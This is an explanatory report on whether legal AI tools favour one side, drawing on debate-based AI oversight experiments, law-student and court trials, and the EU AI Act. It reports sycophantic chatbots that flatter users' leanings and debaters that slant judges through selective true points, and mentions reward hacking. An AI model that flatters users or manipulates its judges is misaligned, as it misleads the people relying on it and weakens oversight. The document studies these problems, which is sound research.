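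Recent tests of framing mostly examine answers instead of search results. *FramingQA* (2026) asks models to classify legal questions by topic and varies the wording of the request. In one example, a model answered yes both when asked whether a question was about courts and when asked to confirm that it was not. A search tool that checks each case with the prompt "This supports the landlord, correct?" could make the same mistake.

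A limited search found no study that put opposing parties' versions of the same question to a legal database and compared the cases it returned. Zheng and colleagues' collection would make a similar test fairly easy for housing law. It contains 6,853 yes-or-no questions about eviction and related law, each linked to the statutes that answer it. An evaluator could write every question once as a landlord and once as a tenant, then count how often the right statute appears in the results for each. Because the same statute is right for both, the merits could not explain a difference between the two counts. As with requests for drafts, the evaluator would need several wordings for each party.

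### Why court decisions about AI errors cannot give error rates

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database contained 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* gives a total of 2,203 in October 2026, including 1,264 from that year.

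The database's entries are useful as case reports. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the database records ten instances of invented case law, seven of misdescribed case law and one of false quotation. The lawyers represented a man suing an airline, and they and their firm had to pay $5,000. In 933 matters across the database, a party cited a real authority for something it does not support. Output from commercial research tools also appears in court filings. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

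The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI. A thousand filings with errors would mean a rate of 10% if lawyers and litigants had used AI in 10,000 filings, but 0.1% if they had used it in a million. The rapid growth could reflect worse tools, more users or more suspicious judges. Charlotin also suspects that many cases are missing. The mix of errors is uncertain too, because an invented case is easier to notice than a misdescribed one.

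Sorting the entries by side would not solve these problems. The database records whether a lawyer or a self-represented person used the AI, but has no column for plaintiff or defendant. Someone could add this from the court files, but the totals would mostly reflect which parties use AI and which opponents check citations. People also cite cases that support their own position, so nearly all the invented cases will favor whoever filed them. If a tenant drops a viable claim because of a tool's wrong answer, there is no filing for a court to examine. A brief that omits adverse authority but makes no false statement also falls outside the database's scope.

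## Debate experiments and the need for evenly matched advocates

When a landlord's brief leaves out the case that decides a dispute, courts rely on the tenant's lawyer to bring it up. If opponents reliably corrected each other, one-sided AI tools might do little harm as long as both parties had one. In *debate*, a method for overseeing AI systems, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model decides between them. This method depends on the same kind of correction. Few debate experiments involve law, but they offer some of the best evidence on whether hearing both sides leads a judge to the truth. The theory behind debate assumes that the two advocates are about equally skilled.

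### Debate and its likeness to a trial

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

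"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passport delays beforehand, because each debater has a reason to raise the fact that helps its answer.

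A debate can also settle a question whose full justification is too long for anyone to read. Suppose a debater gives a count of the prime numbers below a million. An opponent who knows the count is wrong says which half of the range contains the error, and the first debater must then defend a count for that half. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle a class of problems (PSPACE) thought to be much larger than the class the judge could settle by checking one system's answers (NP). They offer this as an analogy, since neither people nor AI systems debate perfectly.

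Outside mathematics, the debate method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues present this as something to test, and they consider trials a useful comparison because lawyers and experts explain unfamiliar matters to judges and juries. But their debaters can choose what to argue and may give the same answer, while a lawyer's side depends on who the client is. Their debates are also meant to train a system that can then answer questions without debating, whereas a legal tool's arguments are used in real disputes.

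The claim about lies fits some legal disputes better than others. The tenant's lawyer can refute an invented case by looking it up. But if the dispute is over whether a text message counts as a forwarding address, neither party is lying, and the result may depend on who argues better.

### Where equal skill enters the argument

Irving and colleagues say that the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. They suggest using the same model for both sides. Some later experiments do this. For example, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures a judge's accuracy when two copies of the same debater argue.

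Two copies of a model are evenly matched only if the model argues equally well for both sides. If its training text contained many more briefs by governments than by individuals, the copy arguing for the government might have an advantage.

A simple model shows what this could do to the judge's decisions:

P(judge picks the right side) = logistic(t + s)

The logistic function turns a logit back into a probability. Here t is the advantage of truth, or how much easier it is to argue for the side that should win. The skill gap, s, is positive if the better advocate is on that side and negative if on the other.

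With t = 1 and equal skill, the judge is right 73% of the time. If the model argues better for governments by 0.8, then s is +0.8 when the government is right, and the judge is right 86% of the time. When the individual is right, s is −0.8 and the judge is right 55% of the time. If each side is right equally often, average accuracy falls only to 70%. A researcher who reported only the average would barely notice a problem, yet individuals would lose 45% of the disputes they should win, while governments would lose 14% of theirs. Governments would win 65% of all disputes, although they should win half.

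The average hardly changes because the extra accuracy when governments are right makes up for most of the loss when individuals are. This holds for stronger and weaker advantages of truth as well:

| Advantage of truth (t) | Accuracy with equal skill | Government is right | Individual is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% | 43% | 61% |
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 55% | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% | 77% | 86% |
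| 3 | 95% | 98% | 90% | 94% |

The skill gap distorts outcomes most in close disputes. When it is larger than the advantage of being right, as in the first row, people with the better case lose more often than they win.

Unequal skill can even raise average accuracy. If t is 1 and the government is right in 80% of disputes, the biased model leads the judge to the right result 80% of the time, compared with 73% for an even-handed one, so a developer who chose on average accuracy would pick the biased model. Debate experiments that involve different kinds of parties should therefore report accuracy separately for the disputes each kind should win.

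A gap of 0.8 means that the better advocate wins 69% of evenly balanced debates. A gap that large is plausible between two different models, since OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4o at that rate in the experiment described next. None of the debate experiments here measured how much better a single model argues for one kind of litigant than for another.

### Arguing for what the model believes

A model's own view of the question may create a skill gap. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 moral and opinion questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who needs to pass. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's answer as its belief. The models then debated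 one another, with three turns each of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against its own belief, it rated those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that models may argue more elaborately against their beliefs, as people sometimes do when lying, but they are unsure whether this effect applies to AI.

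The judge's own leanings could explain both results. The judge usually chose the same answer to a question no matter which debater argued for it. Across formats, the more common answer won 78% to 86% of the time on average, compared with about 58% to 64% expected from coin flips. Models with similar training probably agree on many moral questions, so the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs.

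If two debaters share a belief, one defends it and the other argues against it. If they disagree, either both defend their own beliefs or both argue against them. The only debates that match someone who believes their assigned position against someone who doesn't are therefore those where both debaters favor the same answer, and the judge is likely to favor it too. A better test would have a believer and a nonbeliever defend the same position, in separate debates, against the same opponent.

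If the effect is real, an advocate model whose training led it to believe that landlords are usually right would argue better for landlords, even against a copy of itself. The effect would also help the judge whenever the model's belief was correct. Suppose that t is 1, that arguing for the believed side is worth 0.8, and that the model believes the right party in 90% of the disputes that landlords should win but only 60% of those that tenants should win. The judge would be right 83% of the time when the landlord should win and 73% of the time when the tenant should. Tenants would do about as well as with an advocate that had no beliefs, and landlords would do about 10 percentage points better.

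If the split between winning and quality also held for briefs, a mirrored test could produce conflicting results. A tool could appear to favor landlords when measured by win rate but tenants when measured by ratings of the briefs' quality.

The result may not carry over to law. The debaters had no documents to search or cite, while a lawyer's tool works from statutes, cases and a record, and those sources could matter more than the model's view. Models may also lack stable beliefs about hard legal questions, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models' answers to such questions often change from run to run. The experiment also used only one judge, a model that is now old.

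### The advantage of speaking second

In some of their debates, Carro and colleagues had the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if the order made no difference. In all but one of the pairings, the second speaker won far more than that.

The judge may have given too much weight to the last thing it read, or the second speaker may have benefited from answering an argument when the first could not reply. An experiment by Irving and colleagues isolates the second effect. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, taking turns revealing one pixel to a simple image classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the classifier picked the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for pixels chosen at random. The honest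 program won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. The classifier saw all six pixels at once and could not tell which came last, so the 3-point difference came from being able to respond.

Court procedure often gives one party the last word. A defendant who asks a court to dismiss a case usually files both the first brief and a reply to the plaintiff's response. If an AI judge favored the side with the last word, it would help defendants on these motions. Researchers would need to test the size and direction of the effect for each judge model, because the models in Suttle and Lillis's experiment did not all favor the same position.

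### Human judges in debates and consultancies

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it before deciding. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. A lawyer reading a research memo and a tenant asking a chatbot about a deposit are both examples. But in most consultancy experiments, the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the results are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

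Many early experiments used questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters, who quoted from the story. It dropped the original proposal's rule that a debater caught in a lie must lose, because even strong human debaters make honest mistakes. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped judges who couldn't see the story. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

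The largest of the recent experiments with people is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited non-experts and retained 507 of them across five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy, and chose again. These are the results for people who decided alone:

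| What the participant saw | Participants | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 and 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 and 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 and 73 |

After the debate, 19 of the 92 participants switched to the right answer and 4 switched to the wrong one. After the consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their confidence rose more than that of any other group in the table. If lawyers react the same way, reading a one-sided memo could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

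The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect from a study with 507 participants. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the 95% interval around its final accuracy runs from about 48% to 68%, so its judges may have ended up no better than chance. The final 9-point difference between debate and consultancy is also too small to establish with groups of this size.

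Debate also did not fully correct judges' mistaken starting beliefs. Participants who began with a mistaken general belief about the topic went from 20% correct to 44%, while those who began with the correct belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. A judge who assumed that tenants usually exaggerate might move toward the tenant after hearing both sides, but still decide wrongly more than half the time.

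Combining several people's decisions helped more. When the researchers sorted participants into groups of three after the fact and took each group's majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. This is mildly encouraging for appeals, where panels of judges vote.

People who were more confident in their decisions were more often right in these debates. In a larger pool that included participants who later discussed the question in groups, 61% of the decisions after the debate were right, compared with 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But confidence may be misleading when a debater exploits the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that in manipulated debates, the most confident human judges were right less than half the time.

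### When debate helps a model judge

Model judges gained less than people did. Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. These are the results for six of them when the researchers did not instruct them to hold any particular belief:

| Judge model | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
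| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 and the decline in Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. Some judges did improve when the researchers had instructed them to hold a belief. Half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's assigned beliefs were correct, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 60%.

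The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information they lack. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, which left little for a debate to add. In court, a judge can usually read both briefs and the cases they cite, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where debate added little. But a judge who doesn't search for further authority is somewhat like a person who can't see the story, and might gain a lot from an opponent who cites a case the first brief left out.

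A different format produced better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic's response to the solver's raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, and most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer incorrect ones.

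In the three combinations where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct decisions the researchers reviewed when it had no critic, and in 16% to 31% when it had one. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, it is easy to test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions and whether the judge checks the criticism.

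Further rebuttals made almost no difference, so a single critique was nearly as useful as a full debate. By contrast, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round helped when the judge was weak and its decisions were used to train the debaters. A lawyer checking a memo is closer to the first situation. Asking a second model to criticize the memo once may be enough if the model is good at spotting errors and the lawyer follows up on them.

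A critic can also create side bias. If it spots weak arguments by tenants but misses similar ones by landlords, the judge would reject more of the tenants' bad arguments and still accept the landlords', even as overall accuracy improved. The defense lawyer that Jeong and Lee added to their verdict predictor had a similar effect, mainly changing who suffered from the errors.

### What swapping sides and simultaneous turns can fix

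Researchers already know how to deal with some imbalances. Irving and colleagues suggest debating each question twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time, or having both debaters speak at the same time. In later experiments, the debaters also swap sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues had every model argue for both positions. In the simultaneous debates, they also showed the judge the arguments in both orders.

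These methods work well for comparing two models, but they do not remove a bias that both models share. Suppose model A argues better than model B by 0.6 on either side, both models argue better for governments by 0.8, and t is 1. If the individual is right, the judge reaches the right result 69% of the time when A argues for the individual and 40% when B does, or 55% on average. If the government is right, the average is 84%. Swapping sides removes the effect of A's advantage over B but not the effect of the 0.8 advantage for governments.

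| Source of the advantage | Advocates swap sides | Both speak at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate model is stronger overall | Balances it on average | No effect |
| One speaker can answer the other's latest argument | Balances it if the speaking order also changes | Removes it |
| The judge favors the argument placed first or last | Balances it if the order on the page also changes | Balances it only if the judge sees both orders |
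| Both models argue better for governments | No effect | No effect |
| Both models miss the authorities that individuals need | No effect | No effect |
| The judge leans toward governments | No effect | No effect |

Swapping sides is also practical mostly in experiments. In a lawsuit, the landlord uses a tool to argue the landlord's case, and nobody can make the landlord use it to argue the tenant's case for half of the proceedings. An arbitration service that used AI to write arguments for both parties could make the swap, but the arbitrator would have to read twice as much.

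Even if the right party wins, a debate can leave the judge with a slanted view of other issues. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually argue for a correct answer in many ways, and can choose which true points to make, how to frame them and in what order so as to influence the judge on another matter. In their mathematical model, a slant too small to affect the verdict can add up over many rounds. For example, the tenant might win the deposit dispute because the list was late, while both advocates kept describing the scratches in ways that made the tenant seem careless. That could hurt the tenant if the landlord later sued over the damage. If both advocates were copies of the same model, swapping them would not remove the slant.

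Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent keep challenging individual statements and also check for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This leaves less room for a persistent slant but does not eliminate it. It also depends on the opponent recognizing the slant, which a copy of the same model might fail to do.

Irving and colleagues also mention a handicap, like the 6.5 extra points that the second player gets in the board game Go. If an AI arbitrator's advocates argued better for governments by 0.8 on the logit scale, subtracting 0.8 from the government's side would bring accuracy back to 73% for both parties. To set the handicap, the arbitration service would need a comparison with lawyer-written briefs to separate the effect of the advocates from the effect of the government having better cases. The gap could also differ between tax and immigration disputes, so a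 single handicap might overcorrect in one area and undercorrect in the other.

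## How lawyers, litigants and courts respond to one-sided AI help

A biased tool changes the result of a case only if nobody corrects it along the way. Suppose a research tool omits an authority that the tenant needs in 20% of deposit disputes. The tenant may still find it by other means, or the court may. The landlord's lawyer has to disclose it if it is controlling, but only if the lawyer knows about it. This table uses invented figures to show how often the omission would go uncorrected:

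| Who checks for the tenant | Court does its own research and misses 50% of omissions | Court uses the same tool and misses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer, who misses 30% | 3.0% of disputes | 5.4% |
| Nobody but the tenant, who misses 95% | 9.5% | 17.1% |

The same tool does almost six times as much damage in the worst case as in the best case. Researchers have measured some steps in this chain, but usually to answer other questions.

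### Trials with law students

Most randomized trials of AI in legal work measure whether it helps people work faster or better. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

A later trial had better results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from 2024: the reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), each of 127 students did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The tools were especially helpful for drafting persuasive letters. If only the landlord's lawyer had such a tool, the landlord would gain an advantage even if the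 tool favored neither side.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes an experiment in which about 100 law students worked through a client's problem in stages. Those who used AI to pull the source materials together did that task 50% to 70% better than the others. They also did better in the next stage, when everyone worked without AI. This is good news for training lawyers, and it also suggests that early research shapes the work that follows. If the tool had left out the client's best case, the students would probably have missed it in their unaided analysis too.

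In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, while strong drafts sometimes got worse. An even-handed tool might therefore narrow the gap between a tenant's inexperienced lawyer and a landlord's expert one.

A limited search found no trial that compared how much one tool helps people on opposing sides. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning each student to represent a landlord or a tenant, and to work with or without AI. Subtracting AI's improvement to tenants' briefs from its improvement to landlords' briefs would measure the side bias that remains after people have checked the tool's work. The trial would have to be large, because estimating the difference between two gains takes about four times as many participants as estimating one overall gain with the same precision.

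### A court assistant for debt cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a human trial with results by side. Courts grant *default judgments* when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The study was a collaboration with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in that time.

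The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer. They found that the court should have refused 4% of the requests, reduced the amount in 10%, and required corrections in 32%. They had drawn 92 of the cases from all requests, whether granted or not. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects serious enough for refusal, so all of its errors in that sample favored the debt buyers, without any help from AI.

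The team then built an assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the passage it relies on. In the trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster.

Worledge and colleagues did not present their results by side, but the plaintiff was always a debt buyer, so catching a defective request protects the defendant and accepting a valid one helps the plaintiff.

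| What the defect should lead to | Defective requests caught, without and with AI | Valid requests accepted, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (11 defective) | 73% and 82% | 82% and 91% |
| A smaller judgment (18 defective) | 61% and 94% | 93% and 91% |
| Correction (44 defective) | 86% and 89% | 69% and 82% |

The assistant seems to have helped both sides, but the evidence that it helped defendants is thin, because the improvement from 73% to 82% is a difference of one case. The trial's rules also favored plaintiffs slightly, because any requirement that a student had not reached after ten minutes counted as satisfied. This probably affected the slower, unaided students more, so it may account for some of the improvement in catching defects.

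The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might catch fewer. The quotations probably helped. The researchers cite *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

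Worledge and colleagues also tested the assistant for bias by giving defendants names typical of different races and genders. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, but this test would not show whether the assistant favors debt buyers.

### How far judges defer to automated advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Most of the evidence on judges comes from criminal risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews this research and finds little sign of automation bias. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no score. Another study found that automated recommendations influenced sentencing less over time.

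These findings are only partly reassuring about research tools. A judge can weigh a risk score against the rest of the file, but a research tool helps determine what the judge reads. Human corrections can also introduce bias. In the sentencing study, judges' departures from the recommendation were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

A much larger experiment gave judges a research and drafting assistant called JudgeGPT. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to receive JudgeGPT with training in its use, JudgeGPT with only general training, or no assistant. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The rate of appeals fell slightly. The researchers found little evidence that the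 assistant changed how judges wrote about women or Islam.

None of these main outcomes shows which party won. A stable appeal rate is weak evidence against side bias, because the parties who lose more often may be the ones who can't afford to appeal. Researchers could use court records that identify the parties to check whether governments or landlords won more often after judges got the tool. The random assignment would rule out differences in the cases' merits as an explanation.

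The training also led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarizing text and less for open-ended legal questions. That might limit side bias, since a judge who asks a tool to polish a finished paragraph has already chosen which authorities to cite.

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Most of them used AI at least occasionally, while PYMNTS reports that 38% had never used it in their judicial work. With so few replies, the figures for all federal judges could be quite different.

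### Flattering advice and settlements

Many people fear that sycophantic tools will push opposing parties further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested this more generally, with 1,500 people and 30 economic decisions, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI for a few minutes before deciding.

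The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but talking to it still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth (0.22 standard deviations). Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot apparently gave people useful information despite its flattery, since choices converged more when it raised more opposing arguments. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, the convergence almost disappeared, but the gap still did not widen.

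If the result carries over to lawsuits, AI advice could lead to more settlements. Suppose the tenant in the deposit dispute estimates a 65% chance of winning, and the landlord puts the tenant's chance at 35%. That 30-point gap is above the 25 points at which the parties in the earlier example go to trial. If AI advice narrows the gap by a fifth, to 24 points, they settle. If they split the difference, the tenant gets half of the $1,800, or $900.

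Side bias could still affect this settlement. If the tool also lowered both parties' estimates by 5 points, the difference would remain 24 points and they would still settle, but the tenant would get $810, which is $90 less. Measuring convergence would not detect that loss, and no court would see the case. The experiment therefore counts against the fear that flattery widens the gap between the parties' estimates, but not against the possibility that a tool shifts both estimates in the landlord's favor.

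The participants were also ordinary people making decisions without an opponent. A litigant who is angry with a landlord may pay less attention to opposing arguments. People who used AI less than weekly converged less, and the same might be true of many first-time litigants.

It is unclear whether people would choose a tool that challenges them. Participants in that experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the standard one. But in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss personal problems with three chatbots, and 54.6% preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the neutral and challenging ones. The results are compatible because the standard chatbot in the first experiment was already sycophantic, so people may like sycophancy only in limited amounts.

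### Litigants without lawyers

Many people now consult AI before or instead of a lawyer. In a 2026 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), written by a criminal defense attorney, cites these figures and describes clients who arrive with 20 pages of AI research. Someone facing a charge naturally asks how to get it dismissed, and the answer may say little about the prosecution's evidence. A lawyer can point out what is missing before the client turns down a plea offer, but someone without a lawyer may never learn that anything was left out.

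Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the share of non-prisoner federal civil cases with a self-represented party rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The growth was concentrated in case types that rely on formulaic documents.

There is little sign so far that self-represented litigants who use AI win more often. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented people and used writing style to identify those that AI had probably helped draft. Courts were more likely to dismiss these complaints, and the cases ended earlier. This doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse, because it may have enabled people with weak claims to file when they would otherwise have given up, and a detector based on writing style will make mistakes.

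The study also covers only people who sue. Tenants facing eviction and people with unpaid debts are usually defendants, often in state courts, and useful advice from a chatbot might prompt them to respond to a lawsuit they would otherwise ignore. In the Los Angeles debt cases, where 94% of defendants don't respond, even a somewhat biased tool could help defendants if it told them to file an answer before the deadline.

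### Prosecutors with heavy caseloads

A prosecutor has the legal training to check a memo but may not have the time. The shortfall can be large, as at the Los Angeles court, whose attorneys had four minutes for a review that took the study's research assistants 14 minutes.

In a busy prosecutor's office, even a small bias in a tool could affect many people. Suppose an office screens 10,000 arrests a year with a tool that wrongly recommends charges in 3% of them. If prosecutors catch half of these mistakes, they will still wrongly charge 150 people a year. Suspects often have no lawyer at that stage and are unlikely to see the tool's memo. Since most convictions come from guilty pleas, a trial will rarely expose the mistake. A defense attorney with an equally good tool can contest the charge later, but by then the suspect may have spent time in jail or lost a job.

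It is unknown whether real offices would miss half of such mistakes. An office could find out by having experienced prosecutors review a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's recommendation, then comparing their decisions with the office's.

### When two biased tools cancel out

A biased tool can do harm even if both parties use it, as the logit model from the section on test design shows. Take evenly balanced disputes in which the parties' lawyers are equally good. Suppose that using the tool adds 0.8 to the landlord's side but only 0.4 to the tenant's, and that a court that uses the tool leans toward landlords by another 0.4.

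| Who uses the tool | Landlord's net advantage | Landlord wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50% |
| Only the landlord | 0.8 | 69% |
| Only the tenant | −0.4 | 40% |
| Both parties | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both parties and the court | 0.8 | 69% |

When both parties use the tool, the help they have in common cancels out, and the difference of 0.4, which is the side bias, remains. The biases of two tools cancel out fully only if they run in opposite directions. For example, the tenant could use a different tool that adds 0.8 for tenants.

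The table also shows that a tenant is still better off using the biased tool. If the landlord already has it, the tenant's chance of winning is 31% without the tool and 40% with it. Keeping the tool from tenants because it is biased against them would therefore hurt them. It would be better to improve the tool's work for tenants or give them a different one.

The court's own tool can add to the landlord's advantage, as in the last row. A court that relies on the same tool as the parties is also less likely to notice what it left out. Searching a different database, or asking a law clerk to research the losing side's position independently, gives the judge a check that running the same tool again doesn't.

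Some errors cancel out on average but still lead to wrong results. If a tool omits the decisive authority equally often for landlords and tenants, neither group gains overall. But a tenant who loses because both lawyers and the judge missed the same case is not helped when a landlord loses the same way in another court.

### What professional rules and the EU AI Act require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's abilities and limits, and how much of its output they must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion warns that a tool trained on biased material may produce incomplete or discriminatory results. It does not call for lawyers or vendors to test whether a tool serves opposing parties equally well. A lawyer who confirmed every citation in a landlord's brief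 could comply with the opinion and still not know that the tool does worse for tenants.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for courts by classifying AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. Tools that only lawyers use are outside this category. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes that the Act's human oversight requirement addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14(4)(b) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to this tendency in themselves.

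The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The instructions for these systems must, where appropriate, describe how they perform for specific groups of people. A court could argue that tenants and landlords are such groups, but the Act does not mention opposing parties or expressly require separate results for each side. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a court buying a tool should confirm which date is in force.

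Individual courts' rules and purchasing contracts may require more. A court that bought an assistant for default judgments could make the vendor report what share of defective requests the assistant catches and what share of valid ones it accepts. The Los Angeles researchers calculated both rates from data they already needed to measure overall accuracy.
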